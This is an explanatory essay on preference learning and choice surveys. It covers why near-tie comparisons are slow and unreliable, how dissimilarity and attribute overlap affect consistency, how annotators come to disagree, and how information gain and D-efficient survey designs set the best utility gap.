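Reading time can easily hide the effect of closeness on response times. Researchers often treat non-decision time as constant when people compare pictures, but Sawarni and colleagues note that with language it may depend on the text. In the mouse-tracking study, the two responses together averaged 272 words. At about a third of a second per word, reading them takes on the order of a minute. Another 20 words would add several seconds, which is more than the whole difference between reversed and repeated choices in the money experiments.

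People also differ in how fast they read and press buttons, and in how cautious they are, so ten seconds may be quick for one person and slow for another. Comparing each person's times only with their own other times reduces this variation. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) did this with MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons by 227 crowdworkers, and also grouped the comparisons by text length. They then trained a reward model on the assumption that faster answers meant stronger preferences. It scored 47.2% on a benchmark, while a model that ranked the strength of preferences at random scored 47.7%. One likely reason the times didn't help is that they included extra work, such as rating the strength of each preference and justifying it.

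An answer can also be fast because the person gave up. *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (Gonçalves, 2024) analyses a decision-maker who weighs the benefit of a better choice against the time it takes. As questions get harder, this person first takes longer. Past a certain point, though, useful evidence arrives so slowly that thinking isn't worthwhile, and the person guesses quickly. Accuracy falls throughout. This pattern depends on the person recognising how hard the question is. In the money experiments, answers were slowest when participants were indifferent between the options, so they apparently did not give up on close choices, but an annotator who has to compare two long technical answers might give up.

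### The cost of asking near ties

Near ties therefore take more of a person's time and produce less reliable answers. In the model with a = 1 and no reading time, 100 units of time allow about 101 answers at a gap of 0.2, of which 61 are correct, and about 207 answers at a gap of 2, of which 204 are correct. A learner still shouldn't always ask the easiest question, since it may already be able to predict the answer. But counting only the number of questions ignores the extra time that near ties take. Li and colleagues account for it by giving their learner a fixed amount of the person's time, so slower answers leave room for fewer questions.

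How much the extra time matters depends on how long the rest of the task takes. If the person needs one unit of time to take in each question, the near tie takes 1.99 units in total and the easy question 1.48, so the near tie takes about a third longer instead of twice as long. When two responses take a minute to read, a few more seconds of deliberation make little difference unless the person starts rereading them. For language-model comparisons, the loss of reliability is therefore probably a bigger problem than the lost time, but for quick choices between simple options the lost time can matter just as much.

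## What else makes a comparison hard

One question can be much harder than another with the same utility gap. Tversky and Russo (1969) asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which were equal in area. The inmates picked it 85% of the time over the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time over the one with a different shape. In *Moderate Utility*, He and Natenzon (2023) use this and similar results to argue that a model of choice needs a measure of how different the options are, as well as how far apart they are in value.

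### Dissimilarity and dominance

In a *moderate utility* model, the chance of choosing option x over option y is

P(x over y) = F( (utility of x − utility of y) / d(x, y) )

where d is the dissimilarity of the two options and F is an increasing function that equals 50% when the gap is zero. If F is the logistic curve, this is the logistic choice model with β = 1/d. The rationality coefficient then belongs to the pair of options as well as to the person. For the rectangles, the product of β and the gap is 1.73 when the shapes are alike and 0.71 when they differ, so changing the shape had the same effect as shrinking the gap by about 60%.

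He and Natenzon retell an old example about a child who can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical to the first except for small improvements such as a bell. The child still can't decide between this bicycle and the pony, but immediately prefers it to the first bicycle. If only the utility gap mattered, both choices should be equally hard, because the first bicycle and the pony are equally attractive and the better bicycle beats both by the same small amount.

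The choice between the bicycles is easy because one *dominates* the other, meaning it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Nobody has to decide how much a bell is worth to see that a bicycle with a bell is better than the same bicycle without one.

A lottery experiment with 21 students at Caltech found the same pattern. The experimenters adjusted a safe lottery and a risky one until each student was about equally likely to choose either. They then added a third lottery that dominated the safe one. Students chose it over the safe lottery 95% of the time but over the risky one only 78% of the time, although the utility gap should have been about the same.

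The bicycle and the pony are a *near tie by tradeoff*, in which the options differ a lot but their advantages cancel out. The child sees the differences clearly but doesn't know how to weigh them. Robot speeds of 4.9 and 5.1 m/s are a *near tie by similarity*, in which the options are almost the same in every respect, and the robot's owner can't tell them apart.

### How strongly the attributes conflict

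To predict which tradeoffs are hard, a model needs a formula for dissimilarity. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) add up the absolute differences in value across attributes. They then divide the overall utility gap by this sum to measure how easy the comparison is. The ratio is 1 when one option dominates, because all the differences favor it, and close to 0 when large advantages and disadvantages nearly cancel.

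They illustrate the idea with phone plans. Plan C costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte of data. Plan A costs $11 plus $3.45 per gigabyte, and plan B costs $32 plus $1.60. For a customer who uses 11 gigabytes a month, the comparisons work out as follows:

| | A compared with C | B compared with C |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee | $0.05 more | $21.05 more |
| Data charges | $11.00 less | $31.35 less |
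| Overall saving (the gap) | $10.95 | $10.30 |
| Sum of the differences | $11.05 | $52.40 |
| Ratio | 0.99 | 0.20 |

The savings are almost equal, but anyone can see that A is better than C, while B requires some arithmetic.

Shubatt and Yang tested the measure on 662 pairs of such plans. Participants chose on behalf of a customer whose data usage they knew, and earned more for picking the cheaper plan, so every question had a right answer. When a question was repeated, participants contradicted themselves about 5% of the time if one plan nearly dominated the other, and more than four times as often if the ratio was lowest. They also made more errors, took longer and felt less certain at low ratios. These relationships hardly changed when the analysis controlled for the exact difference in cost, so small cost differences alone don't explain them.

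The ratio also predicted inconsistency in choices about risk and delay. The rate of contradiction rose from 16% at the highest ratios to nearly 30% at the lowest for lotteries, and from about 5% to about 20% for delayed payments. The phone plans are the cleaner test because the utility gaps in these other experiments were estimates. But working out someone else's phone bill is a calculation with a correct answer. People choosing for themselves may also be unsure how much each attribute matters to them, which could make tradeoffs even harder.

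However, when options differ in only one attribute, the ratio is always 1, no matter how small the difference. For the line-length experiment, it would predict that people judge lines 1 pixel apart as accurately as lines 40 pixels apart, but they were close to guessing at 1 pixel. The ratio reflects how hard it is to weigh advantages against disadvantages (near ties by tradeoff), but not how hard it is to notice a small difference (near ties by similarity). A designer worried about both kinds of near tie needs to consider the size of the differences as well as the ratio.

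### Holding some attributes equal

The same formula implies that a comparison gets easier when fewer attributes differ. Suppose three attributes count equally, and someone compares an option scoring 10, 7 and 9 with one scoring 3, 15 and 5. The totals are 26 and 23, but the individual differences add up to 19, so the ratio is 3/19, or about 0.16. If the first option scored 3, 14 and 9 instead, its total would still be 26, but the two options would be equal on the first attribute. The individual differences would then add up to 5, and the ratio would rise to 3/5, or 0.6.

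Survey designers call this *attribute overlap*. Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018) tested it in a randomised experiment with 3,320 Dutch adults, reported in *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*. Each question described two states of health and asked which was preferable. The states had five attributes (mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression), each at one of five levels of severity. Everyone received 21 questions, and in the versions with overlap, three of the five attributes were the same for both states.

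The experiment also tested two kinds of colour coding. One used darker shades of purple for more severe problems, and the other highlighted the attributes that differed.

| Version of the survey | Dropped out during the choices | Relative consistency |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap, no colour | 13.7% | 0.75 |
| No overlap, shades of purple | 9.8% | 0.76 |
| Overlap, no colour | 9.6% | 1.00 |
| Overlap, differences highlighted | 8.2% | 1.23 |
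| Overlap, shades of purple | 7.3% | 1.25 |

Relative consistency works like β, scaled so that the average of the five versions is 1. Overlap alone cut dropout by 30% and raised consistency by 33%. Colour alone also reduced dropout but did not raise consistency. Overlap and colour together raised consistency by 64% to 67% over the plain version.

Under the logistic choice model, those figures mean that people who answer a question correctly 73% of the time in the plain version would answer it correctly 79% of the time with overlap, and 84% with overlap and purple shading. Participants also reported that choosing was easier with overlap. Without overlap, their first three answers were less consistent than later ones, perhaps because they were still learning the task. This effect disappeared with overlap.

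Choices alone can't separate consistency from strength of preference, so the comparison relies on random assignment having made the five groups alike. Overlap may also have changed what people attended to, since with it they spread their attention more evenly instead of giving extra weight to the first and last attributes on the list. Jonker and colleagues regard that as an improvement, and their estimates of consistency barely changed when they allowed preferences to differ between versions.

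The drawback of overlap is that an answer gives no information about an attribute that is the same for both options. Jonker and colleagues suspect that fewer than three of five attributes should be equal to learn the most from a given sample. Their experiment didn't vary the amount of overlap, so it couldn't determine the best number.

### More options, and entropy as a measure of complexity

Survey questions often offer more than two options. Swait and Adamowicz (1999), in *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, a working paper that they published as a journal article in 2001, proposed a single number for the complexity of such questions. It is the entropy of the predicted choice, now with a term for each option:

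H = −(Q₁ log Q₁ + Q₂ log Q₂ + …)

Here Q₁ is the chance of choosing option 1 according to the logistic choice model, in its version for several options. Each chance is proportional to the exponential of the option's utility. With β = 1 and logarithms to base 2, some small cases come out like this:

| Utilities of the options | Chance of choosing the first option | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 88% | 0.53 bits |
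| 2, 0, 0 | 79% | 0.96 bits |
| 0, 0 | 50% | 1 bit |
| 0, 0, 0 | 33% | 1.58 bits |

Adding a second poor option to the first question nearly doubles its entropy. Entropy is highest, at log₂ J, when all J options are equally attractive, so longer lists can be more complex.

Entropy is convenient because it combines the number of options and their closeness in one figure. But for questions with only two options, which most learning systems use, it depends entirely on the utility gap. The two phone-plan comparisons would have almost the same complexity score, although one is obvious and the other isn't.

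Swait and Adamowicz used entropy to predict *error variance*, the size of the random part of choices in a survey model. Higher error variance means less consistent answers, or a lower β. They expected it to be highest at moderate entropy. They reasoned that easy questions need little effort and that options nearly equal in value leave little to disagree about, while questions in between require effort that some people don't make.

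Four of the ten datasets recorded real decisions, such as buying yogurt, and six came from surveys about hypothetical choices, such as renting an apartment. Across all ten, error variance peaked at moderate entropy in four and fell steadily as entropy rose in another four. Entropy had no significant effect in the other two.

The falling error variance doesn't mean that people answered the most complex questions more accurately. At a gap of 0.2, for example, doubling β raises the chance of picking the better of two options only from 55% to 60%. Swait and Adamowicz also assumed that everyone in a data set had the same tastes, and acknowledge that differences in taste might explain some of the effect.

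Other survey research generally links complexity to less consistent answers. Jonker and colleagues cite *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods* (DeShazo and Fermo, 2002) among the work supporting this view. But Contu (2013) points out in *Essays on Choice Modeling* that researchers have no common definition of complexity, which makes their results hard to combine. In *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks*, an unfinished study of a survey about health risks, respondents rated how difficult they found each choice. The usual measures of complexity did not fully explain these ratings, which also depended on how similar the options were in utility and on the respondents' own mental resources.

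People differ in how much complexity they are willing to take on. Burton and Rigby (2012), in *The Self Selection of Complexity in Choice Experiments*, let respondents choose whether their later questions would have three, four or six options. About 30% chose six, and respondents whose earlier answers were the most consistent (had the lowest error variance) were the most likely to do so. Burton and Rigby suggest letting respondents choose because a researcher can't easily tell in advance who will cope with harder questions. The finding doesn't show that consistent respondents stay as consistent when they answer questions with more options.

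### When people disagree with each other

When several people answer the same question, a 60–40 split can arise because each person found the question hard, or because two groups have firm and opposite tastes. Researchers sometimes treat a split vote as a sign that the question was hard.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked at why people disagree about chatbot responses. They used two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of responses, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Leaving out pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, they found that annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely reasons, often more than one per pair. The most common were:

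| Likely reason for the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one pair, someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other 53. An annotator who likes short answers would disagree with one who likes thorough answers, but each can choose immediately and would probably make the same choice again. Annotators may also disagree because one of them has overlooked an error in a response. Zhang and colleagues conclude that matters of taste or unclear requests influenced more than 75% of the disagreements.

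The researchers based that figure on their own reading of the responses, since they didn't ask the annotators for their reasons. The strength ratings are more direct evidence. On 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, some annotators *significantly* preferred one response while others *significantly* preferred the other. People are unlikely to give such ratings when they find a comparison too close to call.

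When people are split over a comparison, a reward model doesn't reliably predict a small difference in reward between the options. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models with the logistic choice model and tried to identify strongly split pairs by looking for small predicted differences, which worked slightly worse than chance. The models often predicted a clear winner where people disagreed, so a learner that avoids small predicted differences will not necessarily avoid divisive questions.

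Differences in taste can also look like the effects of dissimilarity. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives an example from an experiment on snacks. KitKat beat M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's beat fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat beat fruit snacks only 61% of the time. If these were one person's choices and only the utility gap mattered, KitKat should have beaten fruit snacks at least 84% of the time. The lower figure could mean that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare, like the bicycle and the pony, but it also fits a population in which nobody hesitates, with 39% always preferring fruit snacks to KitKat and the other 61% always preferring KitKat.

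Si developed a test for this and applied it to the snack data and to an experiment in which people judged how similar images were. In both, differences between people explained the pattern better than differences in how hard the options were to compare. This weakens the case for moderate utility wherever it depends on choices pooled across people. The finding doesn't affect the phone-plan results in the same way, because the phone-plan questions had right answers, as the rectangle questions did, and the phone-plan inconsistency was between one person's answers to the same question.

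The most direct way to tell difficulty from disagreement is to ask the same person again. Someone with a firm minority taste will usually repeat their answer, while someone who found the question hard may well change it. Asking more people gives a better estimate of how the population divides, but it can't show whether any of them found the question hard.

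## How much a comparison teaches at each level of difficulty

A hard question would still be worth asking if its answer taught the learner enough. *Information gain* measures, in bits, how much one answer is expected to reduce the learner's uncertainty about the person's preferences.

### Two ways to compute information gain

Suppose a learner has two equally likely hypotheses about someone, which amounts to 1 bit of uncertainty. In the first, option A's utility is 3 higher than option B's, and in the second, B's is 3 higher. If β = 1 and the person picks A, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to 95%, which leaves 0.28 bits of uncertainty. If the person picks B, the probability of the second hypothesis rises to 95% instead. Either way, the information gain is 1 − 0.28 = 0.72 bits.

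The same figure comes from looking at the answer instead of the hypotheses. Before the person answers, A and B are equally likely, so the learner's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. If the learner knew which hypothesis was true, it could predict the answer with 95% confidence, and only the person's own uncertainty of 0.28 bits would remain. The difference is again 0.72 bits. In general,

information gain = learner's uncertainty about the answer − person's average uncertainty when answering

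The two calculations always agree. By Bayes' rule, for any weights w and any answer,

P(w given the answer) / P(w) = P(answer given w) / P(answer)

If we take logarithms and average over all weights and answers, the left side becomes the drop in uncertainty about the weights, and the right side becomes the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's.

Houlsby and colleagues recommend the second calculation because it is much easier. The entropy of an answer with two options takes one line to compute, while the entropy of a distribution over many weights is usually intractable. The first calculation also needs a separate Bayesian update for every possible answer to every candidate question. In their 2019 simulations, Bıyık and colleagues chose each question from 500,000 candidates with two possible answers each, so the first calculation would have needed a million updates to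 choose one question.

Changing the gap in the two-hypothesis example gives:

| Utility gap | Chance of choosing the better option | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.993 bits | 0.007 bits |
| 1 | 73% | 0.84 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 3 | 95% | 0.28 bits | 0.72 bits |
| 5 | 99% | 0.06 bits | 0.94 bits |

The learner's uncertainty is 1 bit in every row, so the difference in information comes entirely from how reliably the person answers. One answer at a gap of 3 gives about 100 times as much information as one at a gap of 0.2. For the kitchen robot, the same subtraction gives 0.002 bits for "4.9 or 5.1 m/s?" and 0.61 bits for "2 or 8 m/s?".

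An easy question teaches less if the learner can already guess the answer. If the learner is 95% sure that A is better by 3, and gives the remaining 5% to B being better by 3, the gain falls from 0.72 to 0.17 bits. The best query is therefore one that the learner can't predict and the person finds easy. But 0.17 bits is still more than 20 times the gain from the near tie in the top row, even though the learner has no idea how the person will answer the near tie.

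### Two near ties with very different value

Real learners have many weights to estimate, and one answer may say a lot about some of them and nothing about others. *Fisher information* measures how precisely answers to a given query pin down the weights. For the logistic choice model with β = 1, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give it as

Fisher information = p(1 − p) × x xᵀ

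Here p is the chance that the person picks the first option, and x is the list of differences between the two options' features. The *outer product* x xᵀ is a table of the products of all pairs of entries in x. The sum of these tables over all the questions asked is the total information, and its inverse approximates the variance of the estimated weights once there are enough answers.

The first factor, p(1 − p), is largest at 50%, where it is 0.25, and falls to 0.05 when one option has a 95% chance. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided question to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's skill. Near ties taught almost nothing in the previous table because it compared two very different hypotheses, while Fisher information describes small corrections to an estimate that is already about right. The second factor, the size of the feature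 differences, also varies greatly from one near tie to another.

Take the robot arm that carries utensils, with distance from the stove and distance from a person as its only features. Suppose the learner's current estimate is that both weights are 1. It could ask either of these questions:

| | Near tie by similarity | Near tie by tradeoff |
|---|---|---|
| First option's extra distance from the stove | 0.1 | 3 |
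| First option's extra distance from the person | −0.1 | −3 |
| Gap if the weights are 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap if the weights are really 1.25 and 0.75 | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| Chance of choosing the first option in that case | 51% | 82% |
| Fisher information about the difference between the weights | 0.0025 | 2.25 |

The tradeoff question is a tie only for someone who cares equally about the two distances. Anyone who cares somewhat more about the stove will usually pick the first option, so the answers quickly show which weight is larger. In the other question, the options are so similar that the choice is close whatever the person wants. To estimate the difference between the weights with a standard error of 0.1, the learner needs about 45 answers to the tradeoff question or 40,000 to the question with similar options.

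Shen and colleagues tested whether both factors matter when training reward models on chatbot responses. They compared eight rules for selecting pairs, using responses from three language models. With the same number of labels, rules based on the full Fisher information gave better and more stable results than a rule that only sought predictions near 50% or one that only sought large feature differences. However, existing reward models supplied the labels, so the experiment doesn't show how reliably people would have judged the selected pairs.

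That matters because the advantage of tradeoffs depends heavily on the noise model. With the rationality coefficient β, the formula becomes β² p(1 − p) × x xᵀ. If people are a third as consistent on the large tradeoff (β = 1/3), its advantage shrinks from 900-fold to 100-fold. If β were inversely proportional to the size of the feature differences, the two questions would be equally informative.

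Shubatt and Yang's measure of difficulty implies this extreme case. For the person with weights of 1.25 and 0.75, the ratio of the utility gap to the sum of the differences is 0.25 in both columns, so the questions are equally hard by their measure. The measure probably goes too far, because it doesn't account for how hard it is to notice a difference of 0.1. Still, if people find large tradeoffs harder than the model predicts, a learner that assumes the same β for every pair will overestimate what it learns from them.

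### The best gap for measuring the size of a weight

Neither question in the table shows how *large* the weights are. Someone with weights of 5 and 5 would be as undecided as someone with weights of 1 and 1. To learn the size of a weight, the learner has to ask about options that differ in value.

With a single feature, the gap is g = w × x, where w is the weight and x is the feature difference. The Fisher information about w is p(1 − p)x², which equals p(1 − p)g²/w². Since w is fixed, the best question is the one that maximises g²p(1 − p). Taking the logarithm and setting its slope to zero gives

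g × tanh(g/2) = 2

The solution is g ≈ 2.4, at which the person picks the better option 92% of the time.

| Utility gap | Chance of choosing the better option | Information about the size of the weight, compared with the best gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 2% |
| 1 | 73% | 45% |
| 2.4 | 92% | 100% |
| 3 | 95% | 93% |
| 5 | 99% | 38% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 5% |

When the gap between the options is tiny, everyone answers nearly at random, so the answers look much the same whether the weight is small or large. When the gap is huge, everyone picks the better option, and the learner finds out only that the weight isn't small. In between, people occasionally answer wrong, and how often they do reveals the size of the weight, because someone with a larger weight makes fewer mistakes.

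Ordinary linear regression has no such optimum. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) explains that the best design for fitting a straight line splits the measurements between the two ends of the available range, while the best design for logistic regression places them short of the ends if the range is wide enough.

Because 2.4 is a gap in utility, finding options that far apart in practice requires already knowing the weight. *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models* notes that logistic designs in general require good initial estimates of the quantities they are supposed to measure. But a rough estimate is enough to start with. If the learner's estimate is twice the true weight, the learner will choose options with a gap of 1.2 and still get 58% of the maximum information. If the estimate is half the true weight, the gap will be 4.8 and the learner will get 42%.

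Measuring the size of a weight with a standard error of 10% takes about 230 answers even at the best gap, 2.4, and about 10,000 at a gap of 0.2.

Psychologists who study perception similarly estimate both a person's *threshold*, such as the faintest light the person can reliably see, and how steeply the person's accuracy rises around it. *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* describes QUEST, which presents each new stimulus at the current estimate of the threshold, and later methods that choose stimuli to learn the threshold and steepness together. Serrano-Pedraza, Vancleef and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds*, note that researchers often assume a fixed steepness because estimating it as well takes many more trials. Fixing both β and the overall size of the weights in preference learning is the same simplification.

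### Why questions get harder as learning goes on

Early on, a learner can often find questions that are easy for the person but whose answers it can't predict, because the candidate reward functions in its distribution rank the options very differently. As it learns, the remaining candidates rank most pairs the same way. Any question that still splits them evenly must then have options with nearly equal rewards under every candidate, so the options are nearly tied for the person too.

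Let s be the standard deviation of the gap across the learner's distribution, and suppose that the average gap is zero. For small gaps, the logistic formula gives a choice probability of about ½ + gap/4. The entropy of a choice with probability ½ + δ is about 1 − 2.89δ² bits, so the person's average uncertainty is 1 − 2.89 × s²/16. Subtracting this from the learner's uncertainty of 1 bit leaves

information gain ≈ 0.18 × s² bits

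The approximation works when s is well below 1. Every time learning halves s, the next answer teaches a quarter as much.

The widest question the kitchen robot can ask is "0 or 10 m/s?". With the utilities used earlier, the utility gap between those speeds is twice the distance between the owner's preferred speed and 5 m/s. When the preferred speed could be anywhere from 0 to 10 m/s, this question teaches 0.76 bits. Once the learner knows the preferred speed is within 0.1 m/s of 5 m/s, s is 0.2 and the same question teaches only 0.007 bits.

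An easier question doesn't help. The owner would choose 5 m/s over 0 m/s 92% of the time, but the learner already expects that, so the answer would teach it about 0.0005 bits. A learner that selects questions by information gain therefore ends up asking hard ones, because the easy ones have become even less useful. This fits the 2019 simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, in which selecting by information gain reduced wrong answers mainly in the early queries. In later work, they have the robot stop asking once the burden of answering the best available question outweighs what the robot would learn.

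More extreme options can postpone the problem. Doubling all the feature differences doubles s, so a learner that has halved its uncertainty about the weights can restore the information gain by asking about options twice as far apart. The robot can't do this, since its speed in this example must stay between 0 and 10 m/s. A survey about hypothetical products can use more extreme options, but respondents may not take a $900-a-month phone plan seriously.

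### The cost of settling one near tie

A learner may want to know which of two specific options is better, and the obvious method is to repeat the question and go with the majority. At a gap of 0.2, each answer is right 55% of the time. The number of answers n that makes the majority right 95% of the time is approximately

n ≈ 1.645² × p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²

where 1.645 is the point on the standard bell curve with 95% of the area below it. With p = 0.55 before rounding, this comes to about 270 answers. At a gap of 1, 11 answers are enough, and at a gap of 3 a single answer will do. For small gaps the cost grows with 1/g², so halving the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the number to nearly 1,100.

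These figures assume that the answers are independent. Someone who hears the same question 270 times will remember their earlier answers, and asking 270 different people helps only if they share the same preference.

The learner can often avoid the repetition by asking an easier question with the same midpoint. For an owner who would like the kitchen robot to stand still, the gap between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s is only 0.2, but the gap between 0 and 10 m/s is 10. Under the assumed utilities, one answer comparing 0 and 10 m/s settles both questions. This method is only as reliable as the assumed utilities, and it isn't possible when two options differ in a way that no easier comparison shares.

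### When near ties are the right target

Near ties have no disadvantage if people never make mistakes. The person's uncertainty is then zero, so information gain equals the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The learner gains 1 bit from the answer to either "4.9 or 5.1 m/s?" or "2 or 8 m/s?". Each further answer can halve the range, so ten answers narrow a range of 10 m/s to about 1 cm/s.

The same is true if people do make mistakes, but equally often on easy and hard questions. In *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017) analyse a model in which an answer depends on which option is better but not on how much better it is. For example, if people err 10% of the time however close the options are, a question that divides the learner's candidates evenly yields 0.53 bits. Pallone and colleagues prove that the best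 possible gain per question never shrinks in this model, provided the learner can construct whatever options it needs. Picking the most informative next question each time is then also the best long-run plan.

This helps to explain why some selection rules depend only on the learner's uncertainty. Houlsby and colleagues trace one such rule, *maximum entropy sampling*, to regression problems in which the measurement noise is the same everywhere. The person's uncertainty is then a constant, and subtracting it from every score doesn't change which question scores highest. Some human mistakes, such as lapses of attention, fit this description. But the line-length experiment showed that constant noise describes people's answers as a whole poorly.

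Near ties can also be worth the extra answers they require when the goal is to rank every pair correctly. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) studies this goal under the logistic choice model. One example has d pairs of options, each with its own weight, so answers about one pair give no information about the others. All the pairs have a gap of 1 except the last, which has a small gap ε. A method that reduces uncertainty evenly across pairs needs a number of answers proportional to d/ε², because it asks about every pair as often as the hardest one requires. A method that drops each pair once its order is clear needs only about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10,000 answers compared with 200.

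The 1/ε² part comes from the near tie itself, and choosing questions more cleverly can't remove it. Zhao and Jun prove a lower bound on the number of answers any reliable method needs. The main term in the number their own method needs matches this bound up to a factor that depends on the largest gap.

They argue that a reward model has to judge all responses correctly, not just identify the best one. But if the gap is only 0.2, getting a pair in the wrong order leaves the person only slightly worse off. A learner that uses its estimates to choose good responses can usually tolerate that mistake, and would do better to use the 270 answers on comparisons where a mistake would matter more.

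## Utility balance in choice surveys

Researchers use discrete choice experiments to study what people want from products, treatments and policies. In *Social Preferences for Orphan Drugs*, for example, members of the French public compared pairs of treatments for different diseases and chose which one France should reimburse, or neither. Researchers usually fix the whole set of questions, called the *design*, before seeing any answers, so they have to decide in advance how evenly matched the options should be.

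### How researchers construct a design

*Designing and Conducting Stated Choice Experiments* (Bliemer and Rose, 2021) uses the example of laptops that differ in processor, storage and price, with three levels of each. That gives 27 possible laptops, 729 possible pairs, and about 147 quadrillion ways to pick six questions. No computer can check them all, so design software starts with one set of questions, changes it a little at a time, and keeps the changes that improve the set's score.

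The usual score is the *D-error*, which works like this for questions with two options:

1. The researcher supplies *priors*, which are guesses at the weights.
2. The software uses the priors to predict the chance p that people choose the first option in each question.
3. It computes each question's Fisher information, p(1 − p) × x xᵀ, and adds up the results to get one table F for the whole design.
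4. With K weights to estimate, D-error = 1 / det(F)^(1/K).

The determinant, det(F), is a single number that increases as the answers determine the weights more precisely. Taking the K-th root makes the D-error inversely proportional to the number of respondents, so a design with a 20% lower D-error needs 20% fewer people for the same precision. The D-error is useful only for comparing designs for the same survey.

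Researchers usually know something about the weights in advance. ChoiceMetrics points out in the 2024 manual for its design program Ngene that they can at least assume people dislike higher prices. Earlier studies, experts or a pilot survey can provide better guesses. The French researchers set all priors to zero for their pilot and then used its estimates to design the main survey. Researchers can also enter a range instead of a single guess, and the software then averages the D-error over many values from that range.

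### The argument for balance

Designers traditionally set every prior to zero. This assumes that respondents don't care about any attribute, so the options in every question count as equally attractive. The software then can't detect uninformative questions. In ChoiceMetrics's example, respondents choose between two routes, one of which is both faster and has a lower toll. Nearly everyone picks that route, so the researcher learns nothing about how much people would pay to save an hour.

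*The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs* (Huber and Zwerina, 1996) showed that reasonable nonzero priors lead to better designs because they bring the options in each question closer in value. If the attribute differences are equally large, a question that divides people evenly gives about five times as much Fisher information as one on which 95% choose the same option.

Utility balance joined three older principles of design:

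- *Level balance*: every level of an attribute appears equally often.
- *Orthogonality*: the attributes vary independently, so that low prices, for example, are as common with fast processors as with slow ones.
- *Minimal overlap*: the options in a question share as few attribute levels as possible.
- *Utility balance*: the options in a question are about equally attractive.

Only utility balance requires knowing what people want, and it conflicts with the other principles. Bliemer and Rose note that a design can't be both orthogonal and perfectly balanced in utility unless all the weights are zero. Huber and Zwerina use the efficiency of the whole design to decide how much of one principle to give up for another.

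Relabelling and swapping can improve a conventional design. Suppose an attribute has levels 1, 2, 1, 3, 2, 3 across six questions. *Relabelling* exchanges levels 1 and 3 everywhere, giving 3, 2, 3, 1, 2, 1. *Swapping* exchanges them in only two questions, such as the first and fourth, giving 3, 2, 1, 1, 2, 3. Each level still appears twice, so the design keeps its level balance, but the options may now be closer in value.

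Huber and Zwerina applied this process to five designs and reduced the number of respondents needed for a given precision by 10% to 50%. Hauser and Toubia (2005) report in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* that one improved design had 11 balanced pairs out of 15, compared with none in the orthogonal version, and was 33% more efficient. The gains were smaller but still substantial when the priors were badly wrong. However, all these figures come from calculations that assume people answer balanced questions with the same rationality coefficient β as easy ones.

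### Why perfect balance is not optimal

Even if β is constant, a design can be too balanced. Kanninen (2002), in *Optimal Design for Multinomial Choice Experiments*, derived the designs with the lowest D-error. They resemble conventional designs, except that the researcher adjusts one attribute to control the choice probabilities. Price is a natural candidate because it can be set to almost any value.

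The best probabilities follow from a short calculation when each question has two options and each of the K attributes has one weight. Suppose the researcher adjusts prices until every question has a utility gap of the same size g. Then

det(F) ∝ [p(1 − p)]^K × g²

The factor p(1 − p) enters K times because it multiplies the information about every weight. The factor g² enters once because only the overall size of the weights requires a gap. Taking the logarithm and setting its slope to zero gives

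g × tanh(g/2) = 2/K

With one attribute, the solution is the gap of 2.4 that is best for measuring a single weight. With more attributes, the best gap shrinks:

| Number of attributes | Best utility gap | Best choice shares | Utility balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 92% and 8% | 31% |
| 2 | 1.54 | 82% and 18% | 58% |
| 3 | 1.22 | 77% and 23% | 70% |
| 4 | 1.04 | 74% and 26% | 77% |
| 5 | 0.93 | 72% and 28% | 81% |
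| 6 | 0.84 | 70% and 30% | 84% |

The last column uses ChoiceMetrics's measure of balance, which is 4p(1 − p) for two options and reaches 100% at a tie. ChoiceMetrics reports that efficient designs tend to score between 70% and 90%. In this calculation, that range corresponds to roughly three to nine attributes.

A survey with more attributes needs more balance because most of what it has to measure is how the attributes compare with each other, and near ties in which the options' advantages offset each other are good for that. But if every question were an exact tie, the answers couldn't show how large the weights are, and the D-error would be infinite.

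ChoiceMetrics gives a different reason, which is that indifferent people choose at random and random choices contain no information. That isn't quite right, since when two options nearly tie because their advantages offset each other, people's choices can still reveal that the priors are wrong.

How much Kanninen's objection matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. Willingness to pay for a shorter journey is the weight on time divided by the weight on money, so the overall size of the weights cancels out and perfect balance does no harm. But a company predicting how many customers it will lose by raising its price needs to know the overall size, because people with larger weights react more sharply.

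### What balance does to the answers

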